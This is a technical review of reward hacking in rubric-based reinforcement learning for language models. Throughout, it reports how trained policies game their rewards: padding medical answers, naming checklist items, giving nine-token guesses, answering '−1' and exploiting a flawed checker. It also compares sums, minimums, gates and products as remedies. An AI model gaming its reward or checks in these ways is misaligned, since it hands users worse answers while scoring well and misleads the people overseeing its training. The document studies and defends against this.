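*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a controlled test of which patterns are easy for policies to exploit. Wang and colleagues added a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's ordinary score whenever a response contained a chosen pattern, which could be particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a rigid output format. Each run used one pattern, and the bonus was the same for all of them. When asked for the patterns, the model produced the words every time, self-praise 95 percent of the time and the format 66 percent of the time. In training, once a policy began to exploit a pattern, its use of that pattern rose by at least 40 percent over the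 next 100 steps in every case except the format.

However, ease did not determine when the exploitation began. On an instruction-following dataset, the policy began exploiting the difficult format at step 301 and the easy self-praise only at step 478. Wang and colleagues found that policies took up a pattern sooner if it had tended to appear in good responses early in training. That correlation is based on six runs, since the policy never exploited the bonus in the other two. It suggests that which pattern a policy exploits first depends on what ordinary training happens to reinforce, and not only on how easy the pattern is to produce.

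The fixed rate is also an idealisation. Fan and colleagues turned one judge's scores into yes-or-no verdicts and found that truly meeting a criterion raised the average verdict by 0.71, not 1, with a standard deviation across criteria of about 0.37. A sum therefore gives the least reward per unit of weight for the criteria that the judge recognises worst. If these are also the hardest to meet, neglecting them lowers the reward even less than their weights suggest.

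### A mathematics run that lost its accuracy

Yuan and colleagues give the most direct example of a policy abandoning the hard part of a summed reward. They trained it on mathematics problems, and the reward was the unweighted sum of three scores between 0 and 1, for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, so the format and length scores together must have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. Responses became much shorter, and the most common kind was a brief, well-formatted wrong answer.

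None of the three scores was faulty. A correct answer with the same format and length would have earned 3 instead of 2, so the sum still ranked it higher. Yuan and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to "shortcut lock-in", in which most of the responses in a group become short and wrong, leaving few correct ones for GRPO to reinforce. There may also have been a real trade-off, since a model that writes less has less room to work through a problem. If so, the sum did reward neglect of accuracy, because over those five steps the policy gained about four points in format and length for every point of accuracy it lost.

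The effect of a fixed sum of the same three scores depended heavily on the starting model. Training with equal weights led Qwen3-4B-Instruct to neglect accuracy, which fell from an average of 55.9 to 37.5 percent across three mathematics benchmarks. The same weights raised the average accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base from 8.5 to 15.9 percent.

Yuan and colleagues propose adaptive weighting. At regular intervals, their method raises the weight of any score that lags behind the others, fluctuates or has stopped improving. They call it a "soft conjunction" because it multiplies these three signals, but the product only sets the weights. The reward is still a sum, and a wrong answer still earns credit for its format. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the method raised accuracy to 60.7 percent, but the format score was 70.2, compared with 94.4 under fixed weights, and the average of all three scores was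 66.8, compared with 75.4. The experiment shows that a fixed sum can lead to neglect of the hardest criterion and that changing the weights can prevent it, but it doesn't test whether a minimum or a product would also prevent it.

### The medical experiment

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests conjunction with ProRubric, a hybrid method that sums credit over two to five conjunctive groups of criteria, called dimensions. Before training, a language model sorts each checklist of 20 to 30 criteria into dimensions and rewrites each dimension as a paragraph with a failure clause. During training, the judge returns one verdict per dimension.

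One training prompt comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria become four dimensions: recognising the emergency (weight 59), explaining the possible causes (118), describing the examination and tests to expect (36) and communicating clearly (20). A response fails the emergency dimension if, for example, it presents the situation as non-urgent. The other three dimensions carry three-quarters of the total weight, so a response could miss the emergency and still earn most of the reward.

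The main experiment trained the four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO for 300 steps, three times for each reward. Coverage is the rubric score on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' held-out criteria, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both, and a model from another developer supplied the training rewards.

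| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, critical criteria weighted up | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, KL penalty 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Sum, KL penalty 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Sum, plus an appropriateness criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
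| Groups with verbatim criteria | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, failure clauses removed | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric, partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric, a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty 0.04 | 53.6 | 28.4 | 3,300 |
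| ProRubric, plus an appropriateness criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Training with ProRubric lowered appropriateness by 17.3 points, compared with 28.1 for the sum, and raised coverage more. To the prompt "My baby has a fever", the policy trained on the sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One of them requires that the emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. The ProRubric policy's reply was half as long and met both criteria.

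The verbatim-grouping row is the cleanest evidence for the compensation argument because it keeps every criterion's wording and tells the judge that all the items in a group must hold. That alone recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points, and all three verbatim runs scored higher than all three sum runs. In a model twice the size, appropriateness started at 62.5 and ended at 29.5 with the sum and 45.8 with ProRubric. Verbatim grouping accounted for 11.4 points of that 16.3-point difference.

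### What the controls rule out

Capping length isn't enough to restore appropriateness. The trained policies wrote three to four times as much as the untrained model, which could in principle explain the whole loss, but halving the response limit made answers 42 percent shorter and left appropriateness almost unchanged.

Raising the weight of the important criteria was not enough either. The reweighted rubric tripled the weight of the criteria tagged as critical, about 13.5 percent of all criteria, and gave no weight to duplicates and formatting items. If the original weights were roughly equal, the critical criteria's share of the total weight rose from about 14 to about 38 percent, yet appropriateness did not improve. This result counts somewhat against a simple version of the argument, in which the policy neglects the hard criterion because its weight is too low. It fits better with the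 toy model above, where a criterion that the policy almost never meets yields little gradient even at triple the weight.

A KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the untrained model. With the sum, a weak penalty reduced coverage without restoring appropriateness, and a strong one restored most of the appropriateness by preventing most of the learning. ProRubric did much better at the intermediate setting of 0.01, where it kept 48.0 points of appropriateness while gaining 3.9 points of coverage. The gap between the two rewards at that setting, 20.1 points, was the largest in the study. At 0.04 the gap was only 4.3 points, below the 5-point threshold the researchers had set in advance.

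The training prompts and rubrics didn't cause the problem either. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, reached an appropriateness score of 66.3 when each example was the best of six responses by rubric score. This was well above the untrained model and every policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model also matched ProRubric on HealthBench, though it lost 5.7 points on a medical exam benchmark where ProRubric lost almost nothing. Sustained optimisation of a summed rubric score therefore did harm here that mild selection by rubric score did not.

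All these figures depend on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with individual physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another overall (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect), but less well on complex responses. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, ProRubric's advantage over the sum was 6.1 points instead of 10.8. A third judge, GPT-5.6-luna, scored the sum at 14.4, ProRubric at 20.3 and verbatim grouping at 22.4. The results from all three judges show a benefit from grouping, but not all show a further benefit from ProRubric's rewriting in medicine.

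The researchers also measured the incentives before training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescoring them. Naming a concrete item from the checklist without analysing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points out of 100 but lowered the verbatim-group reward by only 0.3. Paraphrasing an answer moved either reward by about one point, a rough indication of the noise. Adding a needless high-risk test left the summed reward unchanged but lowered the reward by 5.8 points under ProRubric, where the failure clauses can penalise it.

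However, deleting the key recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9 points under the sum, 0.8 under verbatim grouping and 2.2 under ProRubric. Grouping removed the reward for easy points but hardly increased the reward for the key recommendation. The derivative predicts this for a policy that seldom completes a group, because missing one more criterion in a group that has already failed doesn't change the score.

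### Results that the argument does not explain

Weakening the conjunction did no harm, which suggests that conjunction isn't what makes these rewards work. ProRubric with four levels of credit per dimension did as well as the all-or-nothing version. So did a single holistic 1-to-10 score with no explicit AND, applied to the original checklist. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* therefore doesn't claim that hard conjunction is the better operator. None of the successful rewards scores each criterion separately and then adds up the results.

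Every policy trained without a KL penalty also ended far below the untrained model on appropriateness. The compensation that remains between dimensions can't be the main reason for this loss, although the researchers attribute the loss to it. The single-dimension version puts every criterion into one conjunction, so a high score on one criterion can't make up for a low score on another, yet it scored 36.9, no better than the version with several dimensions. It also gave identical rewards to every response in about two-thirds of its groups, which weakens the learning signal.

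A more likely reason is that most criteria require something to be present. Adding a paragraph rarely makes a response fail such a criterion and may make it pass another, whether the reward is a conjunction or a sum. A policy can therefore raise its chance of meeting all the requirements by writing more about each. In the edited answers, adding relevant but unrequested material raised the summed reward in all four domains studied, including by 22.7 points in medicine and 10.8 in science, but also made many more of the answers redundant.

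If a conjunction mainly rewards adding the last missing piece of a nearly complete group, as its derivative implies, training on it should complete those groups first. It did, but so did training on the sum. Seeing that order is therefore not evidence that the conjunction caused it.

Support for the argument is mixed in the other domains. To compare domains, the judge scored responses on four general criteria, including whether they answered the main request first and avoided repetition. Training on a sum lowered this score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. ProRubric did better than the sum in all four domains.

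In science, verbatim grouping, holistic scoring and rewriting the criteria one by one each recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. Science criteria tend to require a derivation instead of a mention, and naming an item earned nothing under the summed reward, so a conjunction had few easy points to remove. The science rubrics also had about 7.5 criteria each, some with negative weights, while rubrics in the other domains had 27 to 32. With only four domains, the study can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's number of criteria and weighting.

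Writing is the clearest counterexample to the claim that a sum always leads to neglect. The writing rubrics were also additive, and they rewarded unrequested material almost as much as the medical ones did. The paper suggests that writing policies may integrate new material instead of appending it, but leaves the question open. The untrained model scored lowest in writing, at 38.9, so it may also have had more to gain from adding content.

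### The case that rubrics leave things out

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) report the same reversal in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* but explain it differently. In their account, the main problem is that rubrics list what a good response should contain but leave out most of the ways it can be bad. A rubric can name twenty facts worth mentioning, but it is much harder to list every way an answer might be misleading, bloated or irrelevant.

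In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on medical and scientific questions with a weighted sum as the reward. Three frontier models then compared its responses from before and after training. In the medical run with the more accurate training judge, they rated the trained model's response better on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but rated the untrained model's response better on 78.4 percent when they did not. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

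Mahmoud and colleagues then classified 12,956 rubric items. Items that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2 percent of the weight, and items that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 percent. During training, the share of items satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent for the first kind and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent for the second. They describe this evidence as correlational, and they had enough compute for only one run per configuration. Since every run used a sum, the experiment can't separate the effect of what the rubric omits from the effect of adding up what it includes.

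The appropriateness criterion in the medical experiment helps to separate the two explanations. The researchers added one fixed criterion to every checklist, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. If omission is the problem, this addition should help even under a sum, and it raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2. That gain is almost as large as the one from verbatim grouping, which changed no criteria. ProRubric gained 10.8 points over the sum on its own and 17.1 with the extra criterion. Because 17.1 is close to the separate gains' combined total of 19.0, the two remedies seem to correct largely different faults.

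That comparison probably overstates the support for the omission account. The added criterion covers nearly what the physicians' criteria check, so using it comes close to training on the test. It also carried a large share of the total weight, between a sixth and a third, depending on how many dimensions the prompt had. Even so, regrouping alone seems unlikely to have been able to replace it. A conjunction makes every listed requirement count, but it cannot penalise a fault that no requirement mentions. ProRubric's failure clauses partly address this by adding conditions that the original checklist lacked. Removing them lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, about the size of the variation between runs, although the researchers removed only the clauses with recognisable wording and so may have understated their effect.

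Judge error is another cause, separate from omission and aggregation. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a weaker training judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three frontier judges rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The most common error, accounting for 32.9 percent of all wrongly credited cases, was accepting a response that met only one part of a criterion requiring two. A judge that applies a conjunction by reading a group of criteria together may similarly pass the group when one criterion is unmet.

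### Prerequisites instead of groups

A designer can also keep the sum and make some of its terms depend on others. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, share the worry that success on additional criteria can offset failure on essential ones. They label each criterion as essential or additional, and a gate sets the reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if two or more are only partly met. Otherwise, the reward is the weighted sum. Their full method beat training on final-answer checks alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 vision-language benchmarks. It also changed how the trainer checks each criterion, so these gains don't show what the gate contributes by itself.

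Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, work with relations between particular criteria. Credit for using evidence well, for example, should shrink if the facts are wrong, but a response with sound facts and little evidence should keep its credit for the facts. A conjunction of the two would cancel both. Lv and colleagues have a language model draw a graph of such prerequisites for each rubric, and they replace the judge's score pᵢ for a criterion with

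qᵢ = pᵢ × ∏ ( qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼᵢ ),

where the product runs over the prerequisites j of criterion i. The factor λⱼᵢ is the share of the credit that survives if the prerequisite fails. They set it to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 where the criterion doesn't apply at all without the other. If evidence use scores 0.9 but its strong prerequisite, factual accuracy, scores only 0.3, the adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40. The reward is then the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

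Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 66.4 across medical, writing and legal benchmarks after training on the plain sum, and 72.6 after training with a soft gate built from the graph. With a hard gate built from the same graph, which removes all the dependent credit when a prerequisite fails, it averaged 64.0, worse than with the sum. The three methods ranked in the same order on a second model. Lv and colleagues suggest that hard gating removes deserved credit when the judge's scores are noisy. On human-labelled cases, the hard gate preserved only 23 percent of the credit that responses had legitimately earned, compared with 65 percent for the soft gate.

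This seems to conflict with the medical experiment, where verbatim groups did better than a sum. The difference may be due to where the AND is applied. The hard gate acts on separate scores, so one mistaken verdict on a prerequisite removes the credit for everything that depends on it. In the medical experiment, the judge gives one verdict on the whole group, and the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues catalogue suggest that such verdicts are often lenient. The conjunction may therefore be soft in practice, which would also help explain why explicit partial credit performed just as well.

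The graph helps only if it describes real dependencies. With randomly rewired prerequisites, the medical score fell to 55.8, below the sum's 56.7, whereas the correct graph gave 62.9. Lv and colleagues also tried an ordinary sum after writing each prerequisite into the text of the dependent criterion. Across both models and all three benchmarks, this raised the average from 66.5 to 70.2, more than half the way to the graph's 73.3. Much of the damage they attribute to summing therefore comes from criteria that don't state when they should count. As they acknowledge, neither the graph nor the rewording can supply a criterion that the rubric omits.

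## Giving credit only when the main objective is met

Rubric experiments involve many criteria, missing requirements and judge errors, so it is hard to tell how much the combining rule contributes to a failure. Li and colleagues study a simpler case with two 0/1 scores: a primary score that is hard to earn, such as correctness, and an auxiliary score that is easy to earn, such as brevity. They prove how a sum and a gate behave in a small mathematical model, then train language models with several rules on the same problems. The gate preserved most of the correctness, but the minimum usually did not, and in most settings it did no better than an average.

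### A hard score and an easy one

The mathematical model has one prompt, three kinds of response, and two parameters. For the assistant, the responses could be solving the problem, guessing a short answer, and writing something useless that earns neither score. The compatibility η is the chance that a response is both correct and brief, and it is the same for solving and guessing. The primary success rate ρ is the chance that solving gives a correct answer, given that the response isn't both correct and brief.

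A guess is always brief, so it meets both sub-objectives with probability η and only brevity otherwise. Solving meets both with probability η, only correctness with probability (1 − η)ρ, and neither with probability (1 − η)(1 − ρ). If η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, solving is correct 91 percent of the time and guessing 10 percent of the time. The table shows the reward for each outcome under four rules, and the expected reward for guessing and solving.

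| Rule | Neither | Brief only | Correct only | Both | Guessing | Solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gate, λ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.505 |

The average pays slightly more for guessing, even though solving is correct nine times as often. The minimum pays the same for both.

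### Why a symmetric rule favours the easy score

Theorem 1 covers every symmetric rule that never falls when a score rises and that gives a higher reward for one success than for none. If η and ρ are both below 1, the expected GRPO updates drive the probability of guessing to 1, whatever mixture of responses the policy starts with.

The reason is mostly visible in the expected rewards. Guessing and solving have the same chance of meeting both sub-objectives, so that outcome can't separate them. In all other cases, guessing earns the payment for a single success, f(0, 1), every time. Solving earns the equal payment f(1, 0) only with probability ρ, and f(0, 0) otherwise. Guessing is therefore ahead by

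(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × ( f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) ),

which is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045 for the average in the example.

GRPO uses advantages instead of raw rewards, so the proof needs another step. If the other rewards in a group stay fixed, raising one response's reward never lowers its advantage, so guessing has a higher average advantage than solving throughout training. Solving can still become more likely for a while if the policy samples it much more often, because both kinds of response displace useless ones. But since advantages average zero over the policy's responses, once the useless responses are nearly gone, guessing must have a positive advantage and solving a negative one, and guessing then replaces solving.

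Li and colleagues computed this for η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, starting from a policy that solved 45 percent of the time, guessed 5 percent of the time and was useless the rest of the time. Solving became more common at first, but after 10,235 updates the policy was guessing 99 percent of the time.

Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the true objective. If only correctness matters, guessing is worse than solving whenever ρ is above zero. If the designer values correctness at w_P and brevity at w_A, guessing is worse only when ρw_P exceeds w_A. A designer who values the two equally should prefer guessing in this model, so the average gives the right result.

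The model also leaves out the response a designer would most want, one that is reliably both correct and brief. Averaging would give it a reward of 1, more than for guessing or solving. Theorem 1 therefore applies only to a policy that has not learned to solve problems briefly. The theorem also describes long-run behavior. With η = 0.8, ρ = 0.5, and a starting policy that solves 19 times as often as it guesses, guessing takes about a million updates to reach 99 percent.

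### What the minimum predicts in the same model

Theorem 1 requires a rule to give a higher reward for brevity alone than for neither correctness nor brevity, and the minimum gives zero in both cases. A wrong answer therefore gets no reward for being short, but a correct answer that is too long also gets none. Guessing and solving then differ only in outcomes with zero reward, so both have an expected reward of η.

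Li and colleagues prove that when two kinds of response have identical rewards, the one that is more common at the start takes over. In this model, the minimum removes the incentive to guess without adding one to solve. By the same argument, it would preserve solving if the policy already solves more often than it guesses, and would otherwise lead to guessing. If η is zero, no response earns a reward, so the policy doesn't change.

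In a real language model, the chance of meeting every objective at once depends on the kind of response. A short guess is occasionally right, and then it gets the full reward. A careful solution may be right most of the time but almost never fit the length limit, in which case the minimum gives the guess a higher reward on average.

### What the minimum did in training

The experiments trained models on mathematics problems with GRPO for 500 steps. The brevity score was 1 for responses under 200 tokens. Separate runs used the score for negative final answers mentioned earlier, which stands in for a flawed grader. The table gives pass@4, the share of held-out problems for which at least one of four responses is correct. The Llama models had their own problem set, so their figures aren't comparable with the Qwen ones.

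| Model and auxiliary score | Untrained | Correctness alone | Average | Minimum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, brevity | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.138 | 0.142 | 0.453 |
| Qwen3-4B, brevity | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.581 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, negative answer | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.026 | 0.387 | 0.494 |
| Qwen3-4B, negative answer | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.051 | 0.632 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, negative answer | 0.811 | 0.939 | 0.081 | 0.083 | 0.935 |
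| Llama-3.1-8B, negative answer | 0.873 | 0.926 | 0.075 | 0.235 | 0.936 |

With the brevity score, both Qwen policies trained on the minimum ended up writing nine tokens per answer, just enough for a number in the required format. The policies trained on the average did the same.

The minimum's expected reward is exactly the rate of responses that are both correct and brief, which explains why it led to nine-token guesses. That rate was 0.006 for the untrained 1.7B model, whose answers averaged 479 tokens. Training on correctness alone raised it only to 0.043, because most of the correct solutions were too long. The guesses skipped working through the problem but were right one time in eight, for a rate of 0.125, about three times as high.

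However, the same models could score higher on the minimum than they did by guessing. Policies trained with the gate reached a joint rate of 0.164 at 1.7B and 0.332 at 4B, compared with 0.125 and 0.205 for policies trained on the minimum itself. Because training on the minimum did not find these better policies, the result is more a failure of optimisation than a case of reward hacking as Li and colleagues define it. Their definition concerns policies that are optimal for the combined reward.

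The held-out scores suggest how the policy got stuck. A single response from the 1.7B policy was right 12.5 percent of the time, and at least one of four responses was right only 14.2 percent of the time. If the four attempts were independent and each had a 12.5 percent chance on every problem, at least one would be right about 41 percent of the time. The policy must have been giving almost the same guess each time, so most groups contained eight equal rewards and no information about how to improve. The gate avoids this because it gives half the reward for a long correct solution, so the policy can learn to solve problems first and shorten its solutions afterwards.

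Results from the Llama models fit this explanation. Before training, they answered about half of their problems correctly, and their brevity limit was 128 tokens. Under the minimum, both models learned to reason within the limit and were correct on 55 to 62 percent of responses, far above guessing but well below the 76.6 percent they reached with correctness alone. Under the average, the 3B model gave bare guesses that were right less than 30 percent of the time, so the minimum protected correctness better for that model. A minimum seems to work when the policy can already meet both sub-objectives at once reasonably often, and to favour lucky guesses otherwise.

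The negative-answer score puts the minimum at a greater disadvantage. On the 95 percent of problems whose solution isn't negative, every response earns zero, right or wrong. A policy that solves every problem therefore has the same expected reward as one that solves only the problems with negative solutions and answers "−1" to the rest. The 1.7B model kept its negative answers at 3.9 percent and lost some accuracy, while the 4B model gave negative answers 76 percent of the time and lost nearly all its accuracy. The reward favours neither outcome. No designer would deliberately require negative answers, but the result shows how much a conjunction depends on every score in it being worth requiring. If one score rewards bad behaviour, a sum encourages that behaviour, while a minimum withholds credit from good responses that lack it.

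### The gate

Li and colleagues call their method Trust-Anchored Gating, and the primary score is its anchor. With several auxiliary scores xₖ, each with its own weight λₖ, the gate becomes

f = x_P × (1 + Σ λₖxₖ) / (1 + Σ λₖ).

With one auxiliary score, a long, correct answer still earns 1/(1 + λ), whereas the minimum pays nothing for it.

Theorem 2 reverses the earlier result. If ρ > 0, η < 1 and λ > 0, the expected GRPO updates drive the probability of solving to 1 from any starting mixture. A wrong answer always earns the lowest reward in its group, so its advantage is never positive, and the expected reward for solving exceeds that for guessing by (1 − η)ρ/(1 + λ). In the example, the probability of solving reached 99 percent after 395 updates.

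The evidence that a gate makes answers briefer comes from the experiments. The theorem can't show this because its model gives each kind of response a fixed chance of being brief, which the policy can't change. Compared with training on correctness alone, the gate cut the average length of Qwen's responses by 33 percent at 1.7B and 44 percent at 4B, but it also lowered pass@4 by about 3 and 5 points, respectively. On programming problems with an auxiliary score for fast execution, the gated policies matched or slightly exceeded the pass@4 of correctness-only training and wrote somewhat faster programs. Averaging the scores instead lowered pass@4 below that of the untrained models.

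Even with the gate, the policy often wrote brief, wrong answers. At 1.7B, these made up 39 percent of its responses, compared with about 7 percent after training on correctness alone. A wrong response receives zero reward at any length, so the reward does not discourage brief wrong answers, and the policy seems to have learned to be brief on problems it can solve and then done the same on those it can't. Raising λ from 1 to 4 increased the share of brief, wrong responses to 45 percent and lowered accuracy from 28.2 to 25.4 percent. Accuracy still varied little across a sixteenfold range of λ and stayed more than twice as high as with the average.

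### Why a small weight is not enough

Giving brevity a small weight in a sum can fail to provide the same protection under GRPO, because normalizing the rewards can cancel the weight. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the table of expected rewards shows 0.83 for solving and only 0.19 for guessing. But suppose all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong and two of them are brief. The two brief responses each get a reward of 0.1, and the other six get 0. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, each brief response has an advantage of +1.73 and each long one has −0.58. A brevity weight of 0.5 or 0.001 would give the same advantages.

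Such groups are common on problems that the policy seldom solves, and each one pushes it towards brevity at full strength. Li and colleagues calculated how small brevity's weight must be when no response can meet both sub-objectives. If solving succeeds 70 percent of the time, the policy keeps solving as long as brevity's weight is less than 0.88 times the weight on correctness. At 30 percent, the limit is 0.21 for a policy that starts out mostly solving, but even 0.001 is too high for one that starts out mostly guessing. Real training sets mix easy and hard problems, so a single weight has to be safe for the hardest.

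The training runs were consistent with this. With the negative-answer score, weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for the auxiliary score preserved correctness in the 4B model, where pass@4 was 0.616, but not in the 1.7B model, where it was 0.040. Reducing the auxiliary weight from 0.5 to 0.1 in the smaller model delayed the change to negative answers but did not prevent it. A gate avoids the problem because every wrong answer earns zero, whether brief or long, so a group of wrong answers does not train the model toward either length.

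### Choosing which score to protect

A gate is asymmetric, so the designer must choose which score is the anchor. If brevity were the anchor in the example, a brief wrong guess would earn 0.5 and a long correct solution would earn nothing, which is worse for correctness than averaging the scores.

Li and colleagues propose choosing the anchor by experiment. They train a separate copy of the untrained model on each score alone for 300 steps. They then sample responses from each copy and measure how much more probable those responses are under the copy than under the untrained model. The average log-ratio per token is the copy's drift, a form of KL divergence, and the score with the smallest drift becomes the anchor. Their reasoning is that an exploitable score tends to produce behaviour that the untrained model would almost never show, such as giving the same nine-token answer to everything.

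Correctness had the smallest drift in every setting Li and colleagues tested. For the 1.7B model, the drift was 0.29 for correctness and 3.47 for brevity. The two were closest in the 4B model with negative answers, at 0.52 and 1.46. The measurement has to use the trained copy's responses. When they used the untrained model's responses instead, brevity had less drift than correctness in the 4B model (0.15 against 0.68), because those responses hardly ever contain the new behaviour.

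In effect, the method chooses as its anchor the score whose best behaviour was most likely before training. In the three-response model, the drift of a fully trained copy is −log of the starting probability of the behaviour it ends up with. If the untrained policy solves 5 percent of the time and guesses 0.1 percent of the time, the drifts are 3.0 for correctness and 6.9 for brevity, so correctness becomes the anchor. If the untrained policy instead guesses 40 percent of the time, brevity's drift is 0.9 and brevity becomes the anchor.

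A trivial score could be chosen as the anchor for the same reason. If the untrained model already satisfies a checker for polite wording 99 percent of the time, it has almost nothing to learn, so training on that score would produce almost no drift. A main objective that requires new behaviour could be passed over. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true objective, and assume that at least one score has no unlikely shortcut. Their method also allows only one anchor, so it doesn't help a designer who regards both correctness and safety as essential. When the main objective is obvious, as it was in all these experiments, naming it directly takes less work than a trial run for each score.

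### Multiplying correctness by a second score

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) multiply correctness by a learned score instead of adding a bonus. Alongside the policy, they train a discriminator, a model that estimates the probability that a person wrote a given response. The reward is that probability if the response passes an automatic check, and zero if it doesn't.

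The test task was fixing bugs in Python programs, where human programmers usually change only a few tokens. Training on the unit tests alone improved accuracy, but the policy learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. Training on the discriminator alone kept the edits small but didn't improve accuracy. Training on the product of the two scores raised accuracy from 50 to 65 percent, about as much as the unit tests alone, and kept the edits close in size to human ones. These comparisons show that both scores are needed, but not how much of the benefit comes from multiplying them.

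Damani and colleagues describe human-likeness as secondary to correctness in this reward, because the discriminator's score counts only when the response passes. A single wrong response does earn nothing, but on average the product gives correctness no priority. The expected reward is the pass rate times the average discriminator score of the responses that pass. A policy that passes 60 percent of the time with an average score of 0.4 earns 0.24, the same as one that passes 40 percent of the time with an average score of 0.6. Li and colleagues' gate limits this trade-off because a correct response always earns at least 1/(1 + λ) of the full reward, whereas under the product a correct response that looks unlike human work can earn close to nothing.

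This severity is useful when the correctness check is faulty. On countdown-code, a numerical reasoning task with a deliberately flawed checker, training on the checker alone led the policy to exploit the flaw. With the product, true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 percent with little exploitation. An exploit that passes the checker receives almost no reward if the discriminator scores it as unlike human work, but it would still receive half the reward under the other gate with λ = 1. The better rule therefore depends on which score the designer trusts more. A gate with a guaranteed minimum reward limits how much a weak auxiliary score can reduce the reward from a sound primary one, while a product allows a good auxiliary score to cancel reward that a weak primary score gives by mistake.

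Damani and colleagues also point out that the factor multiplying correctness should never be negative. If it were, passing more often would lower the expected reward, and the policy would learn to fail.

### A gated reward for a search agent

Penalties for wasteful behaviour need careful handling inside a gate because they are negative. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a reward of this kind for a four-billion-parameter model that Verma trained to answer questions by searching a document collection. The original reward added five terms: F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer; a bonus for grounding the answer in retrieved text; and penalties for cost, repeated searches and malformed search commands.

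Verma reports that the training score rose to about 0.50 by step 1,000, while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8 percent at step 500 to 19.9 percent. Training broke down at step 1,302 as responses became extremely long, and doubling the length limit did not prevent a second breakdown. Verma blames the summed reward, which let the model earn the behavioural terms whether or not its answer was right. According to the book, the model also learned to search a lot, but the book's log shows about one search per question at step 1,000, as a reward with a cost penalty would encourage.

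The replacement is

R = F + F σ(F) × A,

where F is the F1 score, A is the combined bonus and penalties, and σ(F) = 1/(1 + exp(−F)). The multiplier F σ(F) is 0 when F = 0, 0.31 when F = 0.5 and 0.73 when F = 1. Since σ(F) only rises from 0.5 to 0.73 over this range, the gate is close to multiplying the extra terms by F and a constant. Verma prefers this to a 0/1 gate because a partly correct answer still earns some credit for its behaviour.

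The formula meets the condition on negative factors only if the penalties stay moderate. A better answer always earns more as long as A is above about −1.08. If A is below −1.37, a perfect answer earns less than a completely wrong one. The gate also removes the penalties when the answer is wrong, so the formula doesn't discourage waste on questions that the model can't answer. A response that fails after fifty useless searches earns the same zero as one that fails after a single search. If F is near zero on almost every response, as Verma warns, the gated terms have hardly any effect on training.

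Verma's comparisons support the gate less strongly than the account of the collapse does. In runs that each changed one part of the reward, the version without a gate "survives but worse". Removing the extra terms led to a collapse, so they seem to have helped even ungated. A gate with a fixed weight did worst of all the structural changes, which suggests that the form of the gate matters or that the runs are noisy. The comparison appears to rest on one run per version, and Verma says elsewhere that a single run can't show whether a method is stable.

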